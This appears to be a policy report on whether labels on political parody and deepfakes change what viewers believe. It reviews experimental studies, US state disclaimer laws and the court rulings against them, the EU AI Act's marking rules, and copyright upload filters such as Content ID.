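An operator that isn't sure whether a post is parody or deception can leave it up with a label. The label helps only if it changes what viewers believe. A forgery labeled "parody" is as deceptive as an unlabeled one to viewers who overlook or misunderstand the label. Researchers have tested several kinds of label, mostly on news posts and invented scandals and rarely on parody videos.

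### How often people believe satire

The broadest estimate of belief in satire comes from Poulsen, Bond and Garrett's *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*. They used a survey of a panel of Americans, conducted every two weeks for six months in 2019. In each round, they chose the ten false political stories with the most likes, comments and shares on Facebook and asked whether the main claims were true. Of the 120 falsehoods, 48 came from satirical sites.

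On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for other falsehoods. The figure for the most widely believed satirical claim was about 16%. Some of these answers were probably insincere, because people sometimes endorse a claim that suits their party. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, an average of 4% chose "definitely true" for false statements the researchers had just invented. If insincere answers were as common in 2019, about 3% of people were sincerely certain of the average satirical claim. That figure excludes people who leaned towards believing it without being certain.

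Participants saw each claim as a plain statement, without the source, the picture or the joke, so the result isn't the share of readers who fall for a satirical article. One statement was that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. Many participants had presumably never seen the original article, and Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the humour may have made the claims more plausible. The survey is therefore a better guide to whether people believe satirical claims that have lost their source than to how people read The Onion.

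Belief also varied by party. For eight of the 23 claims from the Babylon Bee, at least 15% of Republicans were certain the claim was true, according to *Too many people think satirical news is real*, an article by the research team in Ohio State News. Democrats more often believed claims from The Onion, and almost one in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Donald Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

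People were more likely to believe claims from stories with more Facebook engagement, and this link was stronger for satire. Once a satirical story had about 50,000 likes, comments and shares, participants no longer doubted its claims more than other false claims. The survey can't show whether wide sharing makes satire more believable or believable satire spreads further. In either case, an operator that can't label everything should start with the satire that people share most.

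### Satire labels

*Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019) compared three notices on inaccurate political posts: a warning from fact-checkers, a warning from other users, and a statement that the publisher described itself as a source of humour. In an online experiment with 218 people, the humour notice worked best, reducing both belief in the posts and willingness to share them, especially among people already inclined to believe the claim. Garrett and Poulsen found no evidence that either warning helped. A second experiment, with 610 people, had similar results.

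The humour notice may have worked better because it explains why someone would publish something untrue. Poulsen and colleagues point out that corrections are more effective when they address the reason for a mistake. A reader who trusts the publisher more than the fact-checkers can dismiss a fact-check, but has less reason to dismiss the publisher's own description of itself. Participants also resented the humour notice less and thought better of the flagging system when they saw it.

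The first experiment compared three notices among only 218 people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from fact-checking. In May 2026, PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on a more recent study that found fact-checks made people less likely to believe political deepfakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that satire labels work than that fact-checkers' warnings don't work.

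The result also depends on the publisher having described itself as humorous. A platform can get that description from an established satirical site, but an anonymous account with one popular clip may not provide one. The account's owner can add a parody label. If viewers respond as they did in the experiments, those who notice the label will be less likely to believe the clip, even if the label is dishonest.

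Labels also hurt honest satirists. People were less willing to share labeled stories and considered their source less credible, according to Ohio State News. Some of the lost shares would have come from people who mistook the story for news, and an honest satirist shouldn't miss those. But others may have come from people who got the joke and thought the label made it less worth sharing. The overall fall in sharing doesn't show how many there were of each.

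### General warnings about deepfakes

Some warnings don't identify which content is fake. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested one that told people computers can now make convincing videos of people saying things they never said. In the first experiment, nearly 1,400 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version, and a random selection of each half saw the warning above the video.

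Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but the warning made people more suspicious of both videos and clearly didn't help them tell the two apart.

In their second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for a Republican. They showed it to 1,925 people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points, so the warning left people with a less accurate idea of his record.

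A general warning at the top of a feed might therefore stop some people from believing an unlabeled parody, but it would also make them doubt real footage. The experiments probably don't estimate well how large this effect is today. Ternovski and colleagues ran them in 2020, when political deepfakes were rare, and participants saw the warning beside the video. People who read about deepfakes in the news may not see a political clip until days later.

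### What people infer from a missing label

An AI label on a particular image gives viewers more specific information, but it can also affect how they judge the images around it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. Each person judged the claims in 24 simulated social media posts. Half of the claims were true and half were false. In each group, half came with an AI-generated image and half with a human-made one.

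One group of participants saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. For the last group, the labeling was wrong on a third of the posts, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

| Post | Effect of having AI labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people believed it |
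| False claim, human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant difference |

The intended benefit was small. People rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it wasn't. Out of 1,000 viewers, the label would stop about 28 from believing the post, and about 151 would still believe it. Across all posts, people with labels in their feeds were slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely significant.

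Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants seem to have treated an AI label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. They also relied on the labels when some were wrong. Earlier researchers found a similar implied truth effect with fact-checks, where warnings on some false headlines lead people to trust the others more.

This is a problem for a platform that uses AI labels to deal with parody. A spoof advertisement with a human impressionist would correctly have no AI label, which could make it more convincing than it would be on a platform without labels. A forger could gain the same advantage by removing the machine-readable mark from an AI-generated clip so that it avoids the label. A satire label would help the spoof's viewers, but Garrett and Poulsen's results don't rule out the possibility that labeling most satire would make people more likely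 to believe the satire the platform missed.

The effect on unlabeled posts needs more testing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found nothing similar. In their own survey, half the posts with AI images made true claims and half made false ones, and they had to write most of the true ones themselves because they couldn't find enough real examples. On a platform where most realistic AI images accompany false claims, taking the label as a sign that a claim is false would be right more often than it was in the survey.

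The wording of the label also matters. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that it was intentionally misleading. If an operator labels an honest parody "Manipulated", many viewers will therefore understand the label as accusing the satirist of deception.

Even a neutrally worded label makes people more doubtful. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) put an AI label on a news article about a proposed public policy. The label made readers consider the article less accurate but had few wider effects. Such doubt does little harm to a spoof that nobody should take literally, but it could hurt a satirist who mixes accurate information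 with jokes.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

The newest experiments test whether a video still influences people after they learn that it is fake. Without a label, deepfakes can mislead people. In research described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, deepfake videos convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that invented political scandals had happened. Fake headlines and audio recordings were equally convincing.

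Viewers can remember labels, at least for a short time. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* describes an experiment in which people watched labeled real and fake videos of Joe Biden. They later identified the source correctly for 93.8% of statements from deepfakes and 84.2% of statements from real videos. The lower figure for real videos is another sign that labels can make people suspicious of real footage.

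But remembering that a video is fake doesn't always stop people from using it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfaked confession. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe, and in the third, a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Before watching, some participants saw a warning that this specific video was a deepfake, while others saw a general warning or none. Control groups in the first two experiments watched a version in which background noise drowned out the confession.

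The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Official (175 people) | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2. Official (275 people) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3. Influencer (223 people) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% | Not tested |

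The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the people who saw it still relied on the fake confession. In the first experiment, 52 of the people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used the video to conclude that the official was guilty.

The official and the influencer didn't exist, which is a reason for caution. Participants knew little about them beyond the video, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story and judged the speaker as a character. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small. In each experiment, 34 to 75 people saw the deepfake with a specific warning.

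A larger study had a similar result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a fictional politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake, and its content therefore likely false, made people less sure of his guilt, but they were still surer of it than people who hadn't seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover also told some participants that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and the voiceover together only halved the video's effect.

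Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because they had no other explanation of who was driving. If that is right, a satire label could work better than an AI label, because it gives viewers another explanation for what they have seen. Knowing that the Harris video is a parody explains the confessions in it, whereas viewers who know only that AI made it may still wonder whether she said something similar. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the two labels on the same video.

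These experiments probably overstate how well real labels work, because their warnings were hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Some people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups had never heard of AI labels, even though several large platforms already used them. Suppose only 40% of the people who would otherwise be fooled notice a label, and it convinces half of those who do. The number of people fooled then falls by just a fifth.

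Recent studies suggest that a label can let viewers know a video is fake and still leave much of its influence in place. Previously, the main worry was that viewers wouldn't recognise a fake, which a good label could fix. All of this evidence comes from serious accusations, and Clark and Lewandowsky caution that people may respond differently to satirical deepfakes.

### Belief and reputation

A fake can also damage a politician's reputation among people who don't believe it. In the study of fact-checked deepfakes that PsyPost reported, corrections didn't repair the politicians' reputations, though the negative feelings had largely faded a week later. This supports WITNESS's argument in the Magyar case that a video can influence viewers who know it is fake.

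For a parody exception, though, that influence doesn't necessarily mean the label has failed, because honest satire is often meant to make people think less of its target. In one experiment, satire lowered a public figure's reputation more than straightforward criticism on the same issue did, ScienceBlog reports. If an operator testing a parody label counted every fall in Harris's popularity as deception, the most effective satire would be rated the most deceptive. The operator should therefore also ask viewers whether they think she really said the words.

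### Does a label ruin the joke?

EFF and the European fact-checkers disagree about whether a label spoils satire, and some judges have sided with EFF. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing people the same parody with and without a satire label and asking how funny it was. The studies of labels have measured belief, sharing, credibility and judgments of guilt. Sharing is the closest of these to a measure of enjoyment, but people also share things because they seem true or important.

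There is slightly more evidence on persuasion. PsyPost reports that in an experiment on policy messages, labeling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, even though 92% of participants said they believed the label. An AI label may therefore not weaken a satirist's political point, though the experiment didn't test jokes.

AI labels may bother people less on jokes than on other content. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups said that disclosing the use of AI would make news and advertisements look worse, but that using AI could make a good impression in humorous images. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a discussion among 18 people. It also may not apply to satire labels, which are more likely to give away the joke.

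A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take several parodies, from broad caricatures to deadpan imitations, and randomly show each viewer a version with no label, a label above the video, a label throughout it or a label at the end. They would ask viewers how funny the video was, whether its events were real and whether they would share it. If EFF is right that some parody needs a moment of confusion, an early label should harm the deadpan imitations more than the caricatures. A label at the end would preserve that moment, but viewers who scrolled away early would miss it, so the researchers would have to let people stop watching at any time.

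## Requiring labels by law or platform rule

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but several American states have required labels on political fakes, and one federal judge has ruled on whether such a label ruins a parody.

A label rule appeals to anyone who must make thousands of decisions a day, because checking for a notice is far easier than guessing what a poster meant or what viewers will believe. Satirists also know in advance what they must do to avoid penalties.

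Checking for a label is easy only after someone has decided which posts need one. To avoid requiring labels on every cartoon, California and Hawaii required them only on fakes that a reasonable person would take for real. That test requires the same judgment about viewers that the label was supposed to replace. Even the officials defending these laws in court had trouble making that judgment.

### California's AB 2839

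AB 2839 let anyone who received a realistic fake of a candidate sue the person who had maliciously distributed it. It applied to fakes that were distributed in the 120 days before a California election and were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Satire was exempt if it carried a notice that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

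That size rule is harsh on parodies of campaign advertisements, which are likely to show a name or slogan in huge letters. A notice of about eleven words won't fit on the screen at the same height, and Kohls said it would cover his whole frame. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the notice would drown out the satirist's message, and objected that the state was forcing satirists to deliver the state's message. He blocked most of the law while the case continued. He left standing one label rule that he thought was reasonable, which required audio-only recordings to include a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between.

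Mendez's final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), issued on 29 August 2025, went further. "Put simply, a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," he wrote. That sentence follows a passage about label size, in which he cites an earlier case where a warning covering 20% of an advertisement was too burdensome. The ruling is therefore stronger authority against huge labels than against modest ones, although the quoted sentence, read alone, would rule out even a small notice. The ruling cites no research on what audiences find funny.

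California asked the judge to delete the size rule and keep the notice. He refused because, without the rest of the law, only satire and candidates' fakes of themselves would have needed a label, while forgeries with no satirical intent would not. He also withdrew his approval of the spoken notice, which turned out to apply only to candidates' fakes of themselves. A legislature that wants labels would do better to require them on realistic fakes in general.

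Mendez didn't doubt that the state had a good reason to act. He accepted that it had a compelling interest in protecting elections and keeping voters from being confused, and mentioned the robocalls imitating Joe Biden that urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means that the state must also choose the least restrictive way of achieving its aim. AB 2839 failed that part of the test for several reasons:

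- It covered fakes that were merely likely to cause harm, whether or not they had fooled or hurt anyone.
- It punished fakes that damaged a candidate and ignored equally false ones that helped.
- It allowed almost anyone who received a fake to sue, even if the defendant had only republished it.

The judge suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about when and where to vote, or one that only injured candidates could use. He also thought California could have relied on fact-checks, public education and tools such as X's Community Notes.

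California's lawyers also struggled to apply the law to the Harris video, which had inspired it. In 2024 they argued that a voter could have believed the video was real. In 2025 they argued that the law didn't cover the plaintiffs' parodies because parody doesn't purport to be authentic. When Judge Mendez asked about the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, and Mendez treated this as a sign that the law was too vague. A moderator applying the same rule would have had to decide whether the video needed a notice, because a post without one breaks the rule only if it needed one.

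The final order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs, Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. It doesn't directly protect other satirists, though they can cite its reasoning.

### Making platforms responsible

California's companion law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that generally stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. A state law requiring platforms to label reposts might meet the same objection,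 though labeling is less drastic than the removal AB 2655 required.

California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the appeal appears to be undecided. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page that Kohls's lawyers have kept up to date, describes arguments from their March 2026 brief. Those arguments all concern AB 2655, so the state may not be contesting the ruling on AB 2839.

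### Hawaii's Act 191

Under AB 2839, a label protected a post only if the post was satire or parody, so someone still had to decide whether it was. Hawaii's Act 191 required no such decision because it exempted any fake with a disclaimer saying it had been manipulated by technical means and showed speech or conduct "that did not occur".

A disclaimer that the events never happened is harder for a forger to exploit than an AI label. A forger can admit that a clip is AI-generated and still let viewers think it recreates something real, but it is much harder to deceive viewers while telling them that the events never happened. The disclaimer also gives viewers the information they most need without requiring anyone to establish the poster's purpose.

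Hawaii kept California's size rule. It also required anyone who made a fake by editing existing media to direct viewers to the original, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains. Kohls would have had to point viewers to the real Harris advertisement. That would have helped anyone checking the video, but it's a lot of added text for a joke. Even a first violation was a crime, and the law defined distribution as conveying information "by any means", which is broad enough to include reposts and text messages.

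Dawn O'Brien, who had about 7,500 Facebook followers, challenged the law together with the Babylon Bee. She wanted to post an AI image of Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". If the law applied to that picture, the disclaimer had to be at least as large as the lettering on the sign. O'Brien told the court she would rather not post it at all. Her case shows that a labeling law can deter people from publishing jokes, and a count of false removals would not include those jokes.

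Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. She agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*), but found that it could use fact-checking, public education and its existing laws instead. Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for corrections to work. The expert agreed that public education would help and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban, but Park held that saving effort didn't justify restricting speech.

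She also found the law too vague, in passages quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*. The law applied to people who recklessly disregarded a "risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Even if it had allowed disclaimers in smaller letters, speakers would have had to estimate that risk themselves, and officials could have estimated it differently for speakers they disliked.

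Both judges may have been too hopeful about corrections. Musk's post of the Harris video drew almost all its views without a label. But one post doesn't prove fact-checking fails, and under strict scrutiny the state has to show that the alternatives wouldn't work.

Hawaii didn't appeal. It agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to *Case closed* (2026), a press release from Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs.

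### Montana's flyers

A Montana law passed in 2025 required a disclaimer on some AI-made election material in the 60 days before a vote. It covered content that depicted a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or otherwise to deceive a voter, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). An official therefore had to assess the intent behind the content to determine whether it needed a disclaimer.

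The dispute began with printed flyers from a political committee, Accountability in State Government, whose treasurer is the former legislator Dan Bartel. The committee had altered photographs of candidates by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates filed complaints. State senator Janet Ellis, the law's main sponsor, defended it in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*: "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure." Bartel's lawyers replied that the flyers weren't fakes.

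One of the complaints dates from 20 April 2026. According to Bartel's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, it was still open in August, when the state's election regulator conceded shortly before a court hearing that the flyers were protected satire. Anyone could have checked the flyers for a disclaimer in seconds, but settling whether they needed one took four months.

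The concession didn't end the case. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that on 16 September Judge Susan Watters blocked Montana from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee, which let them run their planned advertisements in the general election. Like the other judges, she accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law too broad. The ruling is preliminary and protects only the people who sued. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, lists no appeal.

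Minnesota can still enforce its deepfake ban despite these rulings, because Mary Franson waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court ruled on timing, so other states can learn little from its decision about how to write a label rule.

Platforms have much more freedom than states to require labels, because the First Amendment restricts the government. X or YouTube could adopt California's notice word for word. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, welcomes the ruling partly because he prefers private measures against deepfakes to government ones. But California's size requirement would ruin the same videos if a platform imposed it, so platforms have their own reasons to avoid it.

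### The European Union's icons and marks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks in the generators' output, and requires professional users, whom it calls deployers, to disclose deepfakes. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and a code of practice published on 10 June gives companies that sign it a practical way to comply. Munch (2026) summarises the code's commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

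Providers that sign the code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can. They must also offer a tool that checks whether content came from AI and presents the answer in a form ordinary people can understand. The code encourages them to let users put a visible label directly on the output. A satirist could then label the file before posting it, which Kohls didn't do.

Deployers that sign the code promise to use an icon or label that people will notice immediately under normal conditions. An EU icon exists, but a task force is still working on its design and usability. Like any AI label, it belongs on both parodies and forgeries. The code requires deployers to embed the label in the content unless the interface can display it on top. When someone copies the file to repost it, an embedded icon is copied too, but an icon that the website displays over the video is not.

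For "evidently" satirical works, the code keeps the Act's lighter duty of disclosure, which protects the joke and leaves the satirist to work out the label. California took nearly the opposite approach by specifying the size of the letters, even if the label spoiled the joke. Under the European rule, a satirist with a deadpan video could argue that only a notice at the end leaves the joke intact.

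### The repost gap

If Kohls made the Harris video in Europe today as part of his paid work, and the website he used displayed an icon over it, he would meet his duty under the Act. A fan could then download the file and post it for fun without the icon. The Act places no duty on private users or on people who only share a file, and Kohls would not have to plan for viewers outside the audience he expected. Most viewers could therefore see the video without a notice even if everyone involved complied with the Act.

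The code of practice does little to close this gap, because its commitments apply to providers and deployers, and a platform that only hosts the repost is neither.

One reason to exempt private sharers is that most of them can't tell how a clip was made, so a duty to label every fake would fall on millions of people who believed what they shared. California's and Hawaii's laws did cover people who only passed a fake on, which is part of what made those laws so broad. A rule-maker who wants the label to stay on a clip as it spreads has to either hold sharers responsible or make the label hard to lose.

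### How notices get lost

How easily a notice gets lost depends mostly on where it is.

| Place of the notice | What removes it | Effect on the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Title or caption | Reposting the file with new text | Slight |
| Icon displayed by the website | Downloading the file and posting it elsewhere | Slight |
| Small mark in a corner | Cropping the picture | Moderate |
| Large text across the whole video | Almost nothing, short of remaking the picture | Severe |
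| Words spoken at the beginning and end | Trimming both ends | Depends on the joke |
| Metadata in the file | Screen recording and some ordinary file conversions | None |
| Invisible watermark | Heavy editing, or software designed to remove it | None |

The visible notices that are hardest to remove tend to damage the satire most. Invisible notices don't affect the joke, but they help viewers only if a platform looks for them and displays a label.

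Spoken notices work poorly in short clips, though they seem like a good compromise and Mendez at first approved of one. The Harris video lasts just under two minutes. If Kohls had released only the soundtrack, a notice every two minutes would have meant one at the start and one at the end, and anyone could have cut off both. A short clip needs a notice in the middle, where it is most likely to interrupt a joke.

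Viewers can also miss a notice that is present, like the forger's "parody" at the end of a long caption. Many apps show only the first line or two, so a program that reads the whole caption will find a word that most viewers never see. A platform should therefore check the post as it appears on a phone.

Many platforms depend on uploaders to disclose that they used AI. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision on a video of Haifa concerned this kind of reliance. The method works for people who want to follow the rules but forgot to mention AI. Someone who wants viewers to believe a fake has good reason not to disclose it, and a platform that checks only for disclosure will treat that person like someone posting real footage.

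### False satire labels

The less visible a satire label is, the sooner deceivers will copy it, and once they do, it is no longer useful evidence that a video is satire. A forger can hide a word among hashtags and still fool viewers. If the label fills a quarter of the screen, most viewers will know that the video is a fake, so the forgery fails even though the platform has allowed it.

A large label therefore protects viewers whether or not the poster is honest, which is the best argument for California's size rule. It may also spoil deadpan parody, but a platform can reduce that harm by asking for fewer words. "PARODY" in plain letters at the top of the picture takes up far less room than California's notice and gives viewers nearly the same information.

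A visible label also makes it safer for moderators to stop judging the poster's intent, because whether the poster was joking hardly matters if viewers will see the label. If viewers won't see it, moderators must judge intent again, which the rule was meant to avoid.

### What a machine-readable mark can prove

A mark that survives can show that a particular company's tool made a file. This is useful because it doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. But the tool adds the same mark for a satirist as for a forger, before either has posted anything.

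Suppose a platform receives 10,800 clips of candidates. Of these, 9,800 are genuine, 800 are AI parodies and 200 are AI fakes that people post to deceive. The mark survives in 90% of the parodies but only 40% of the deceptive clips, because some forgers remove it.

| Group | Genuine | Parody | Deceptive | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 0 | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| No mark found | 9,800 | 80 | 120 | 1.2% |

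The platform can correctly put an AI label on all 800 marked clips. If it blocked them instead, it would remove nine parodies for every deceptive clip. It would also leave up most of the deceptive clips, because they are unmarked. Only 1.2% of unmarked clips are deceptive, so the absence of a mark is no reason to suspect a clip.

A missing mark is more informative if the platform also has a good deepfake detector. Suppose the detector picks out the 200 unmarked AI clips. Sixty per cent of those are deceptive, compared with 20% of all the AI clips, so reviewing them first would make sense. But this works only because the satirists in the example usually keep their marks. If honest users also lost 60% of their marks, through screen recordings or tools that never add them, only 20% of the unmarked AI clips would be deceptive, the same share as among all the AI clips. A platform should therefore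 measure how often marks survive in harmless posts before it treats a missing one as a warning sign.

### Carrying the original label to the copies

A platform can keep a notice from getting lost by attaching it to copies of the video. X could have recognised the file in Musk's post and added a line such as "This video first appeared as a parody by Mr Reagan". Hawaii's requirement to cite the original rests on the same idea, but here the platform adds the citation and keeps it off the picture.

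A label stating where the video came from avoids the impossibility described earlier, because it is equally true of honest and deceptive copies. It would have left Musk's followers nearly as well informed as Kohls's, and it would contradict a forger's claim that the clip was leaked. No one would have to decide what the person posting the video intended. The label also uses the satirist's own description, which viewers in the labeling experiments found easier to accept than a warning from fact-checkers.

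Matching depends on finding the original. If Kohls had published the video only on a small website, X would have had nothing to match copies against. Heavy editing can also stop software from recognising a copy.

The method also gives people a new way to deceive. Suppose a genuine recording shows a candidate taking a bribe, and the candidate's friends are the first to upload it, with the caption "parody". If the platform copied that caption to every later post, it would tell viewers that real evidence was a joke. Before copying a satire label to other posts, the platform should have a person confirm that the first video is fake. That takes some time, but one check can cover thousands of copies, and it is easier to investigate how someone made a file than why each person shared it.

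## Using uploader claims, appeals and human review

Copyright filters already apply one decision to thousands of copies. YouTube has run the best-known one, Content ID, since 2007. Record labels, film studios and other large rights holders supply reference files, and the software compares each upload with them. When it finds a match, it takes the action the rights holder chose in advance, which can be blocking the video, tracking its audience or collecting its advertising revenue.

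A match from a copyright filter shows that a video contains part of a song or film, but not whether the uploader wanted to avoid paying for the material or to make fun of it. EU countries must let people upload copyrighted material for caricature, parody and pastiche (a work that openly borrows from another). A parody normally has to borrow from its target, so a more sensitive filter catches more parodies along with the piracy.

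### The EU court's limit on filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms liable for what their users upload unless they make "best efforts" to get licences and to block works that rights holders have identified. Large platforms need automatic filters to do this blocking. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the blocking duty, arguing that filters would stop lawful uploads or delay them until they were no longer topical.

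In *Poland v European Parliament and Council*, decided on 26 April 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Poland's challenge but limited what platforms may do. It repeated an earlier holding that a filter breaches freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content". It also noted that the directive requires platforms only to make best efforts at blocking, but to ensure that lawful uploads stay available. Nobody can require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make its own "independent assessment" of whether an exception such as parody applies.

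The Court didn't specify an error rate, so "adequately" could mean many things. In practice, the standard limits automatic blocking to clear cases, such as a complete copy of a new film, and leaves arguable parodies to people. Most EU governments have left the details to platforms and courts. Nobre (2026), in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, compared national laws and found that most only restate the ban on blocking lawful uploads, while a few add safeguards that apply before a filter blocks anything. She worked partly from machine translations and describes the results as indicative.

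### Germany's presumption that an upload is lawful

Germany is one of the exceptions. Its 2021 act presumes that certain uploads are lawful and keeps them online until someone has ruled on a complaint. GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), a copy of the act from the German music royalty society, sets out the conditions. An upload must meet all of them:

- It contains less than half of the work it borrows from, unless that work is a picture.
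- It combines the borrowed material with other content.
- The borrowing is minor, or the uploader has flagged it as legally permitted.

The act defines minor use with fixed limits, which apply only if the uploader has no commercial purpose or earns an insignificant amount.

| Borrowed material | Limit for minor use |
|---|---|
| Film or video | 15 seconds |
| Soundtrack | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
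| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor who commented on the bill for the German parliament, stressed that these limits create only a presumption that a use is legal, which the rights holder can rebut.

An uploader who borrows more can use the flag. When a filter is about to block such an upload, the platform must tell the uploader about the rights holder's request, explain that the use needs a legal basis such as the parody exception, and offer the flag. If the filter catches a file that is already online, the file gets 48 hours of protection even if the uploader hasn't flagged it.

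The platform then informs the rights holder, who can complain. Both sides may comment, and an impartial person has to decide within a week. In the meantime the platform isn't liable for infringement, and it pays the author for the use.

The act allows faster action when a delay would cost rights holders money. A trusted rights holder can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and declares that it seriously harms the work's commercial value. Rights holders can also opt out of the presumption for films and broadcasts until the first showing ends, which mainly protects live sport.

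Kohls would probably have needed the flag, since he used much of Harris's advertisement. If he used half of it or more, he wouldn't have had the presumption even with the flag, however obvious the joke. The limits sort uploads quickly but will misclassify some parodies.

### YouTube's dispute figures

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest annual figures.

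| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Claims that reached the final stage, before a lawsuit | 10,698 |

Uploaders who appealed after a claimant rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. In over 90% of all claims, the rights holder chose to collect advertising revenue, so most of the videos stayed up.

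An uploader can win a dispute without anyone ruling that the claim was wrong. The claimant reviews the dispute first, and the claim expires if they don't respond within 30 days, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Some of the 8.7 million claims may have been valid but not defended by the claimants.

The larger uncertainty is how many of the 99.49% of claims that nobody disputed were wrong. YouTube's numbers are consistent with very different error rates, even assuming that every successful dispute corrected a real error. About 0.7% of all claims were wrong if half of the people who received a wrong claim disputed it and won, and about 7% were wrong if only one in 20 did.

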